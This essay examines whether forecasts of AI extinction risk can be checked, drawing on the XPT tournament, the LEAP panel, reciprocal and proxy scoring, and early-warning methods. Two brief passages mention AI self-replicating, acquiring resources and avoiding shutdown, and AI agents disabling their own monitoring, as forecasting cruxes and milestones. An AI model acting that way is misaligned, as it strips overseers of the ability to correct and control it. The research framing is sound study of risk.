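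Each curve rests on only three horizons, and the data don't show that it keeps its shape after 25 years. Always forecasting 50 percent is also a very weak baseline when events are rare. It scores 0.25, while someone who had said in 1988 and 1997 that no country would go nuclear would have scored a better 0.12 over 25 years. For an event as rare as human extinction, almost any low forecast scores better than 50 percent for as long as humanity survives.

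We also cannot assume that the best short-range forecasters stay ahead at longer horizons. Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell more slowly on the subject where experts had an early lead, which is encouraging. But *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found the opposite when it tested 28 language models on forecasts about a simulated world, such as how large a state's treasury or population would become. Models that ranked higher on a general index of capability tended to forecast better at the shortest horizon (a correlation of 0.67) but worse at the longest (−0.42). The long-horizon correlation is uncertain, with a confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02, and a simulated world may not behave like the real one. Still, choosing a model by its short-range ranking would probably have been a poor way to find a good long-range forecaster.

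Forecasts don't all lose accuracy at the same rate. Specialists can probably keep a useful lead over base rates for ten years, and perhaps 25, when the subject changes slowly and its causes are well understood, as with nuclear weapons programmes. Most of that lead comes from knowing which countries won't change. For borders, where the causes are harder to identify, forecasters did little better than the base rate at 25 years. For superforecasters, the Good Judgment data are consistent with a slow decline in accuracy over the first year, and the XPT adds just under two more years of data.

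None of these figures shows how quickly accuracy fades for forecasts of AI extinction. To measure that, researchers need questions on which some of the events happen, so that they can see who gave those events higher probabilities and how far in advance. Extinction can't supply such questions, so a forecaster could have excellent foresight about extinction in 2026 and none about extinction in 2100, and the scores would look the same.

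## Does short-range accuracy show whose view of AI risk to trust?

Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but people who disagree about extinction also disagree about nearer events whose outcomes can be checked. If the best short-range forecasters shared one view of AI risk, that would be a reason to favour it. In the XPT, the same people answered both kinds of question. When the Forecasting Research Institute announced the results, it planned to compare participants' accuracy on questions resolving in 2024, 2030 and 2050 with their views on the end of the century.

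### Four months of argument

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the tournament's full report, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

Participants first worked alone, making forecasts and writing down their reasons. They then joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later joined mixed teams. Finally, each mixed team read another mixed team's forecasts and arguments. The institute rewarded accuracy on questions that would resolve soon. On long-range questions it rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts, and it gave prizes for written arguments that helped others forecast better.

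Scott Alexander wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill were supposed to produce a consensus. On AI the medians were still far apart when the tournament closed on 31 October 2022:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

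To move from 0.38 to 3 percent, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely to turn up if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. Evidently, most superforecasters saw nothing they considered that strong in four months of discussion, and the experts saw nothing they considered equally strong in the other direction.

The two groups differed much less about priorities. When the institute asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both gave AI the largest share.

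### Why so few people changed their minds

In the journal version of the results, Karger and colleagues call the failure to converge puzzling if participants were methodically weighing clues about a distant future. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and felt freer to do so when a wrong answer would not embarrass them for decades. Two results fit this explanation. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme answers to long-range questions but not to short-range ones. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

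However, someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would produce much the same pattern by applying the same standards to every question, giving ordinary answers about 2024 and alarming ones about 2100. Short-range questions also leave less room for extreme answers, because everyone can see last year's figure and the trend. And people who work among others worried about AI could easily overestimate how common the worry is, even if they reason carefully about AI itself.

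The explanation also applies to both sides. Neither a superforecaster who says 0.38 percent nor an expert who says 20 percent can be scored until 2100. If people reason less carefully when scoring is far off, that could lead sceptics to underestimate the risk as easily as it leads worried people to overestimate it.

Differences in who took part may account for some of the gap. About 42 percent of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The background reading on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5 percent, so some participants may have started from that number and adjusted. Wording can also matter a lot. When the institute asked the general public about extinction, the median answer was 5 percent in one format and about one in 15 million in another that used odds and different examples. Experts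 are presumably less suggestible, but nobody knows by how much.

The discussion was also patchy. Participants had 59 questions to discuss, and Peter McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements about AI. He thought discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks. Others complained that some forecasters made little effort, including some who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. One recalled that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. People who never properly engaged with the other side's arguments would not have changed their minds, however good those arguments were.

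### The first 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* summarises how the participants did. The questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture, so they tested superforecasters on subjects very different from the elections and coups most of them had earned the title by predicting.

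Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of XPT participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from luck. Both groups were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the third percentile. So the participants' skill, or their effort, improved their accuracy on unfamiliar subjects.

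Individual forecasters were less accurate than two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

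Both groups greatly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results that occurred on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
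| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong on every line. They gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6 percent, against the superforecasters' 2.3 percent, which alone favours their view of AI progress by a little under four to one. Multiplying all four ratios together would give about 65 to 1, but the results are not independent, because all of them depend largely on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025. The true strength of the evidence is probably much nearer to four to one than to 65 to 1.

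The experts did worse than superforecasters on two climate technologies. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in AI, but there progress was fast and the experts were more accurate. The AI and climate experts were different people, so the pattern may be a coincidence. But the AI experts could have done better because specialists tend to be optimistic about their own technology, rather than because they understood where AI was going.

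Early results also tend to make forecasters seem to have underestimated the pace of progress, because a question about when something will happen settles early only if it happens early. If AI had still fallen short of gold at the Olympiad in 2025, forecasts that expected gold too soon might have gone unscored for years. Most of this bias will disappear as the later deadlines pass, and it doesn't affect questions with a fixed date.

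An older set of forecasts gives some idea of how well people forecast AI compared with other subjects. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* uses a version of the log score on which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over all the answers scores zero. Forecasters on the AI questions averaged 0.701 when the questions closed, compared with 2.17 for all resolved Metaculus questions with numerical answers. About 70 percent of the AI forecasts scored above zero. So forecasters knew something about AI, but apparently less than about other subjects, unless the AI questions were simply harder.

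### What a correlation of zero can show

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. When it sorted participants into four groups by accuracy, the median risk estimate did not consistently rise or fall as accuracy increased.

These data don't support the claim that better forecasters are less worried about AI, or the claim that they are more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy so far provides "limited evidence" about whose long-term assessments are most credible.

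It is weaker evidence that no relationship exists. With 169 participants, a measured correlation can easily be off by 0.15 in either direction through chance alone. Thirty-eight questions also measure skill badly, especially when several of them turn on the same events. Luck in the accuracy scores shrinks the correlation that researchers observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that reflects skill).

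Suppose a quarter of the variation in accuracy reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry about AI would then appear as 0.15, which researchers could easily mistake for no correlation. The quarter is only an illustration, but luck certainly makes the measured correlation smaller than the true one. XPT participants also all qualified through a forecasting record or a career in the subject, so differences in ability are harder to detect among them than in the general population.

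The problem is worse because the overall score includes subjects that have little to do with AI. For example, forecasters get credit for predicting that hydrogen would stay expensive. A correlation based on the AI questions alone would be more relevant, but it would rest on a handful of results about one period of rapid progress.

The more basic limitation is that the institute correlated short-range accuracy with opinion. Testing whether skill carries over to long horizons requires correlating short-range accuracy with long-range accuracy, which nobody will be able to measure for decades. Suppose the true risk of extinction is 3 percent and skill carries over perfectly. Good forecasters all give estimates between 2 and 4 percent, while half of the bad ones say 0.1 percent and the other half say 20 percent. The correlation between accuracy and worry would be about zero despite the carryover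 of skill, because the bad forecasters' errors lie on both sides. Good forecasters would, however, agree with one another more closely than bad ones do, so researchers could also look at the spread of estimates within each accuracy group. Even close agreement wouldn't prove much, since good forecasters may share a mistake.

### From benchmarks to extinction

People worried about AI can use the XPT's scores to argue that superforecasters underestimate the risk. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance to an Olympiad gold that AI went on to win, and their 0.38 percent for extinction may be too low for the same reason. The argument has some merit, because an AI must be very capable before it can cause extinction, and a forecaster who expects capabilities to arrive late, or never, should give a lower probability of extinction this century.

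In a follow-up survey to the tournament, the superforecasters put AI extinction by 2100 at 0.225 percent, and at 1 percent if they assumed that human-level or similarly transformative AI arrives by 2070. Raising their main estimate of 0.38 percent by the same factor, a little more than four, gives about 1.7 percent. That is still below the AI experts' 3 percent and far below the 20 percent that some worried participants gave. This suggests that a superforecaster who had greatly underestimated AI progress, and fully corrected the mistake, would still disagree with the experts about what happens afterwards.

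They could be wrong about that too, but benchmark results don't test it. Joseph Carlsmith treats the arrival of capable AI, the difficulty of making it safe and people's failure to stop it as separate premises. A score on the MATH benchmark is relevant to the first and hardly at all to the others.

Errors about benchmarks don't always go with similar errors about other aspects of AI. In the Metaculus tournament, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of relevant publications. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, although that could have been chance. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But it notes that the two views need not go together, since someone could expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think human-level AI was a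 long way off. Rapid gains would not be evidence against that person's view.

### Twenty-two people and one subject

If the XPT's participants failed to converge because they had too many questions and too little patience, a smaller, more focused discussion should have produced more agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* describes how 22 people on opposite sides of the dispute worked only on AI. The concerned group were all experts in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

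Neither side changed its estimate much. The concerned group's final median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. Haste and distraction therefore can't fully explain the XPT's result. But the institute had recruited people because they disagreed, and people with firm views are the least likely to change them, so the study can't show how an undecided person would respond to the same arguments.

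The participants' main task was to look for cruxes, meaning questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds about the risk. One leading candidate was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The task was also a fair test of the suspicion, raised in the journal paper, that people worried about AI avoid checkable commitments, because participants were asked to make some.

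The groups made only small commitments. The institute expects one of the best cruxes to close about 5 percent of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

An invented example shows why so little evidence is available. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20 percent and gives a crux a 25 percent chance of coming true. They would raise their estimate to 35 percent if it did and lower it to 15 percent if it didn't, which is consistent because the weighted average is 20. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.12 percent and gives the crux a 5 percent chance. They would go up to 1 percent if it came true and down to about 0.07 percent if it didn't. If the crux doesn't come true, the gap between them shrinks from about 20 points to 15. If it does, both become more worried and the gap grows to 34 points. Each can give a reasonable explanation for either outcome.

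That makes the disagreement look more like a difference over what AI will do once it is powerful than like carelessness about the distant future. The concerned group could hold their view and still expect little to happen before 2030 that would prove it. But the same result would appear if both sides had arranged their beliefs so that nothing could prove them wrong soon, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

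### Scoring the experts as they go

In June 2025 the institute began a longer project that avoids the XPT's problem of forecasts going out of date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the design. Every month the panel, known as LEAP, surveys superforecasters, members of the public and experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry. It is due to run through 2028, and because it repeats some questions, it can record how people change their minds.

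Todd, a panel member, compared some of its forecasts with events in October 2026. The next table combines his figures with results from the institute. One row uses a measure from the evaluation group METR: the length, in hours of skilled human work, of software tasks that an AI completes 80 percent of the time. Another row covers ForecastBench, for which Good Judgment reports the panel's predictions.

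| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| METR's task length by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most said about 4% | 5.7% |
| When AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Superforecasters 2028, experts 2030 | Roughly level by July 2026 |

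Forecasts for mathematics and programming missed by more. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. AI had solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23 percent by the end of 2026, well above the average panellist, and AI reached 53 percent a year early.

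In the first LEAP report, experts gave a 60 percent chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them that AI agents had found, with a computer-checked proof. Under the scoring rules, the experts' forecast does fairly well because they thought a solution more likely than not, but it was a poor guide to timing. Others also expected a solution to take longer. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for solving a problem of that kind was about 2054, and Todd had given it a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

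His tally is one panellist's selection, and most of the questions measure the same surge in AI progress, so the misses are not independent. The panel did better on slower changes. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. Some of the experts Alexander spoke to don't accept that AI progress is unusually hard to forecast. Still, superforecasters' estimates about AI were too low in the XPT and again in LEAP three years later, when they had far more evidence, and nothing in the record that earned them their title showed that this was likely.

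Superforecasters have also been quick to change their minds, which is one of the habits that help forecasters earn that title. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with answers from the same people in April and May 2026. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06, so the difference between the groups roughly halved.

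By then superforecasters expected human-level AI slightly sooner than the experts did. The panel counted AI as human-level only if a system on sale could outperform the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. Both groups thought there was an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

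The XPT's 0.38 percent is out of date in 2026 as a measure of what superforecasters think about AI. They gave that estimate a month before the release of ChatGPT and have since become much more impressed by the technology. Many of them have probably dropped the premises on which they based it.

Superforecasters' newer answers don't look complacent either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked how likely AI was to cause an incident with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Superforecasters put the chance at 70 percent and experts at 62 percent. Superforecasters can evidently expect serious AI incidents and still give extinction a low probability.

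The experts' estimates depend on which experts the institute asks. The median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress is slow to 2030 and 10 percent if it is rapid. In 2022, the XPT's AI experts gave 12 percent with no assumption about speed. Even LEAP's rapid-progress figure is lower, perhaps because LEAP draws on a wider range of people, including many who don't work on existential risk.

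The fivefold difference between the slow and the rapid case is also a better guide to what recent surprises imply than the benchmark scores alone. Panellists at both ends of the range agreed that faster progress is more dangerous, because it leaves society less time to adapt. Someone who accepts that and has underestimated progress should now be more worried than before. How much more depends on their initial estimate, and a sceptic's very small estimate would still be small if multiplied by five.

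### What 2030 can settle

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check whether people who forecast well at five to eight years hold different views on extinction, which would extend the comparison beyond three years.

One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. After AI's results in mathematics in 2026, superforecasters would be unlikely to repeat their 1 percent today, though a yes still depends on how Bostrom uses the term.

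The questions about disasters will be less informative. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01 percent, but even a forecaster who put it at 1 percent would not expect one. Both groups predicted about two international health emergencies, each causing at least 10,000 deaths, so the outcome won't show which group was more accurate.

Participants also forecast how many people in rich countries will be working or looking for work in 2030, and how much of American GDP will come from software and information services. These questions may be more informative than those about AI's test scores, because AI's effects on the world are closer to what the dispute is about. Forecasters who were surprised by the test scores have so far been right that the economy would change slowly. If the economic figures also move sharply, the sceptics will have been wrong about AI's effects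 on the world as well.

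## Can forecasts that will never be scored be checked in other ways?

Forecasts for 2100 will still be unscored after the 2030 questions resolve. Researchers have therefore looked for other predictions to score, such as a forecaster's predictions about early warning signs, AI milestones, rare events that happen often enough to be counted, or other people's forecasts.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

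In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose splitting people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate. The organiser pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median, so nobody needs to know the true answer.

They illustrate the incentive with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win money only if they all give the same number. They could all write zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because anyone who alone changes their answer loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious work, and expect such work to lead everyone to the same figure, they can win only by doing it too. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic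 Monday 11/15*, Scott Alexander calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, an answer people choose without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

The incentive works badly for knowledge that few people share. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes a game in which two players label a picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player is more likely to write that. Karger and colleagues argue that large teams miss little. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent (0.9⁵⁰). This argument applies less well to a specialist's feel for how AI systems behave, which teammates can't look up.

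### The tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people, recruited online, ten questions about the last day of that month, including the price of oil and the temperature in Sydney. One group could win prizes for coming closest to the outcomes, another for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only by lottery. The people who predicted the superforecasters were about as accurate as those scored on outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than the control group. On a second measure, which also counted the ranges people gave, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes.

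Lehmann points out that this experiment didn't test mutual prediction, because the participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters whom the researchers scored on real outcomes. The result suggests that amateurs try as hard when they predict an accurate panel's forecasts as when they predict the outcomes themselves, but nobody knows which panel is accurate about AI extinction.

The second test did use mutual prediction. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid-19 under each of 13 policies, such as a mask mandate or a three-week stay-at-home order. Nobody can observe the deaths under a policy that the government didn't adopt, so ordinary scoring was impossible. The teams ranked the policies in a similar order (a correlation of 0.83). Later research supported part of the ranking, including the low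 rating for a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. The forecasters had rated stay-at-home orders the best single measure, but later research found only weak evidence for them. However, the forecasters were judging a stricter version than most American states tried.

Two of the forecasts, of total deaths without any new policy, could be checked against actual deaths. The forecasters' combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and some 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams' close agreement about which policies would work best did not guarantee that they understood how bad the pandemic would be. They had also read many of the same models and news stories, so their agreement on policies is weaker evidence than it looks.

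### Why AI extinction is a harder case

Narayanan and Kapoor accept these results in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, but they doubt that two of the method's assumptions hold for AI extinction. The first is that extra effort brings forecasters closer to the truth. Forecasters who work harder on Covid-19 find data on infections and deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect extra work on AI extinction to turn up evidence that changes anyone's mind. The second is that forecasters have no easier way to predict one another's forecasts than to work out the right answer, but they can now use the XPT's published medians.

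A formula from Karger and colleagues' own model can be used to estimate how far the prize might pull people from their real beliefs. In the model, a forecaster gives weight α to being right and weight π to matching the others, and π grows with the prize. The best answer is then

f = (αT + πM) ÷ (α + π),

where T is the forecaster's own estimate and M is what the forecaster expects the others to say. The model assumes that T and M are equal, since nobody in it has a reason to expect the others to see things differently. On AI, people know that they disagree. Someone who believes the risk is 10 percent and expects the others to say 1 percent should answer 5.5 percent if the two weights are equal, and 1.9 percent if matching counts nine times as much as being right.

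Even in the Covid-19 test, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their true beliefs, by about 15 percent on average.

The XPT reduced the problem by asking participants for their own forecasts and, on some questions, rewarding them for accurately predicting their peers' forecasts (Clancy, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, 2024). Participants therefore had little financial reason to distort their own long-range forecasts, but also little to work hard on them.

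Rewards for matching can also backfire. Lehmann describes an experiment with a simpler scheme, in which players soon coordinated on false answers that paid better than true ones. They were less truthful than people paid a flat fee, though they had many rounds to learn to coordinate. After reviewing more than 25 schemes of this general kind, Lehmann advises against using them in policy yet, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak.

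Proxy scoring, a closely related method, compares each forecast with the combined forecast of a crowd. *Proxy Scoring Enables Benchmarking LLM Forecasters Without Waiting for Outcomes* applies it to AI forecasters, comparing each model with a pool of the others, and finds that the results correlate strongly with scores on real outcomes. Lehmann also reports a study in which Pavel Atanasov and colleagues added proxy scores on open questions to real scores on resolved ones. The combination identified skilled forecasters better than past results alone, especially when forecasters had short records. In one of the two datasets, however, the proxy scores barely predicted the real ones.

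Proxy scoring works only if the crowd's forecast is close to the truth. An AI expert who puts extinction at 3 percent would score very well if the crowd were other AI experts, but poorly if it were superforecasters.

### Who predicts the other side best

The XPT rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts. The superforecasters who were best at this put the risk of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 0.4 percent, while the worst put it at 7 percent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 percent and 32 percent.

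People who can predict what their opponents will say have probably listened to them. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock says members of the best forecasting teams could summarise a colleague's position so well that the colleague couldn't have put it better. If people who understand both sides of the AI-risk debate mostly end up less worried, that is some evidence that the less worried side has the better arguments, and it could be a reason to trust the lower estimates.

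But people tend to assume that others think as they do (the false-consensus effect). Suppose the median forecast is 1 percent, and everyone guesses that the median lies halfway between 1 percent and their own view. Someone who believes 1 percent guesses correctly, and someone who believes 31 percent guesses 16 percent. The first person looks far more perceptive, whether the true risk is 0.01 percent or 31 percent. Someone who believes the risk is practically zero guesses 0.5 percent and misses by only half a point. If scores are based on the gap in percentage points, the people who predict the median worst will nearly all be those with high estimates.

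Closeness to the majority may not explain everything. The typical expert in the XPT put total extinction risk at 6 percent and the typical superforecaster at 1 percent, so the experts who predicted others best gave estimates well below those of most of their colleagues. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no link between participants' views on long-run risk and their accuracy about real events. Skill at predicting other forecasters doesn't seem to be the same as skill at predicting the world. A fairer test would check whether, among people who hold the same view of the risk, those who predict their opponents well are later more accurate about AI.

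### Early signs of a distant event

Tetlock's "Bayesian question clustering" breaks a distant question into nearer-term ones that forecasters can answer and organisers can score. Experts list events that would be more likely if the distant outcome were going to happen, and give each a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2 means the event is twice as likely if the outcome is going to happen as if it isn't.

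He gave the example of whether autonomous robotic warfare would be widespread by 2025. Experts assigned a ratio of 2.5 to Boston Dynamics' ATLAS robot completing an Army navigation course without a tether by 2020, and 2.0 to an unmanned combat aircraft beating a human pilot in a simulated dogfight by the same year. Tetlock gave no starting probability, so assume 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9:

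| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| ATLAS completes the course | 2.5 to 9 | 22% |
| The aircraft also wins the dogfight | 5 to 9 | 36% |

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two signs are independent given whether the outcome will happen. They may not be, because general progress in AI and robotics would make both more likely. If the dogfight's ratio is only 1.2 once ATLAS has succeeded, the final probability is 25 percent instead of 36.

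Forecasters also can't tell from the ratio alone how much to change an estimate if the sign fails to appear. They need both of the probabilities behind it. Experts might arrive at 2.5 because they give ATLAS a 50 percent chance of success if robotic warfare is coming and 20 percent if it isn't. A failure would then lower the 10 percent estimate to 6.5 percent. Chances of 5 and 2 percent would also give a ratio of 2.5, but a failure would then lower the estimate only to 9.7 percent.

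The ratios are judgments that nobody has scored. Tetlock said he wouldn't claim that the series was correct, because it depended on the experts, and he thought they were very good at generating questions but was less sure about their answers. If both ratios were really 1.5, the two signs together would raise the probability to 20 percent. Nobody can tell from one case which ratios were right, because observers see only whether or not the world heads towards robotic warfare. To check the ratios, researchers would have to collect many questions about the distant future, each with its own early signs, and wait for the answers. For extinction, they would never see a case in which the answer was yes.

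In another example, Tetlock asked whether AI was on course to disrupt white-collar work by 2040 or 2050. The signs to watch for included AlphaGo beating the world's best Go player in 2016, driverless Ubers carrying paying passengers in Las Vegas in 2018, and the automation of half of American accounting jobs by 2020. AlphaGo won, which he thought raised the probability "a little bit". By 2019 he judged that change was coming more slowly than some people had expected in 2015. Someone watching only the Go match would have drawn a different conclusion, so the choice of signs can matter as much as the ratios.

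The conditional trees that McCaslin, Tetlock and others tested in 2024 involve more work in choosing questions. In long interviews, AI experts named events that would change their minds about the risk, and then earlier events that would make those more or less likely. Eight superforecasters estimated how much they would learn about the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 if they knew the answer to each resulting question. By their estimates, the average question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The questions are a real improvement, but the ninefold figure depends on the superforecasters' own untested beliefs about what leads to extinction.

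In 2022 Karger and colleagues proposed also using reciprocal scoring for forecasters' views on which questions are informative, by testing how well forecasters predict one another's views. This could expose careless answers, but a group that shares a mistaken theory of how AI becomes dangerous would still score well.

### Milestones that resolve

Forecasts of AI milestones can be compared with what happened. These comparisons have already shown that superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Having superforecasters predict one another's forecasts would not have revealed this error.

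Milestone forecasts can't settle a disagreement about what happens afterward. Suppose two people both give an 80 percent chance that very capable AI arrives this century. One thinks such an AI would have a 0.5 percent chance of causing extinction and the other thinks 25 percent, so their overall estimates are 0.4 and 20 percent. If the AI arrives, their estimates rise to 0.5 and 25 percent. Both forecast the milestone equally well, and their estimates still differ by a factor of 50.

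Benchmarks are also poor milestones for a long-running test. Sarma and colleagues note that AI systems often reach the top of leading benchmarks within two years, and that test questions leak into training data. Other proposed milestones are closer to what people worry about. Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for developments that would force planners to rethink, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor would like forecasts of changes in the labour market or of military spending on AI, though they admit that these are harder to define.

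Milestones about controlling AI would be more useful, such as how often AI agents disable their own monitoring or how quickly companies catch them doing it. Researchers could score these forecasts within a year or two. The results would help test the later steps in the argument for catastrophe, where superforecasters and worried experts disagree most. However, methods that catch today's systems may fail against more capable ones.

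### Practice with small probabilities

Forecasts of about a thousand improbable events could show whether forecasters exaggerate small risks. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute said it planned to work on methods for improving low-probability forecasts. One study already gives some evidence that incentives help. Lehmann, Atanasov and colleagues found in 2025 that proxy scoring made judgments of improbable events significantly more accurate than simply asking people did, and about as accurate as Brier scoring did. They also tested long lists of either-or choices, which took people twice as long as typing a number and led more of them to drop out.

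In the XPT's survey of the public, answers differed hugely between question formats, so the wording of such questions matters. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect on the tournament's own participants was probably smaller, because experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to both probabilities and odds. That is plausible, and researchers could measure the effect directly by asking the same forecasters about the same rare events in both formats.

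A reader who welcomed this research in *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggested giving less weight to XPT participants who handle small probabilities badly, and asking people to make comparisons. For instance, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent for AI extinction is roughly the chance of tossing eight heads in a row, and the experts' 3 percent is roughly that of tossing five. Someone who wrote 0.38 percent but would much rather bet on eight heads than on AI extinction should lower their estimate. Such comparisons help people say what they believe, but they don't make the belief more accurate.

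A good score on rare coups and earthquakes would not settle whether the skill carries over to AI. Organisers could test that more directly by asking about rare AI events, such as whether an AI failure will shut down a particular port, hospital network or stock exchange within a year. If the list covered enough places, some of these events would probably happen. Forecasters would then have a record on small probabilities of harm from AI, which neither benchmark forecasts nor the old tournaments provide.

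### How much of the gap each method closes

The methods differ mainly in how much of the forecast they compare with reality. They are ranked below by how much each closes the gap between a short-range forecasting record and an estimate of extinction risk from AI, starting with the one that closes it most.

| Method | Compared with real events | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| AI milestones | Forecasts about AI itself | Whether capable AI leads to extinction |
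| Sets of rare events | Small probabilities | Whether the skill carries over to AI |
| Early signs and conditional trees | Whether each sign appears | How much each sign says about extinction |
| Reciprocal scoring | Nothing, on questions that never resolve | Whether either group is right |
| Skill at predicting others' views | Only other people's answers | Whether that skill goes with good judgment of the risk |

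Milestones rank first partly because researchers already have results from them. A large set of rare AI events would deserve to rank above them if someone built one. Early signs rank lower, even though they are the only method with an explicit link to extinction, because nobody can check that link. Reciprocal scoring may still be worth using to make people work harder on questions that have no better incentive, as long as organisers also ask what each forecaster personally believes.

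None of these methods tests whether a forecaster can predict accurately several decades ahead, and the developers of reciprocal scoring don't promise that it will. Karger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that better forecasting could save a very large number of lives even if the gains were modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead. Governments could benefit from better warnings over that period without relying on an estimate for 2100.
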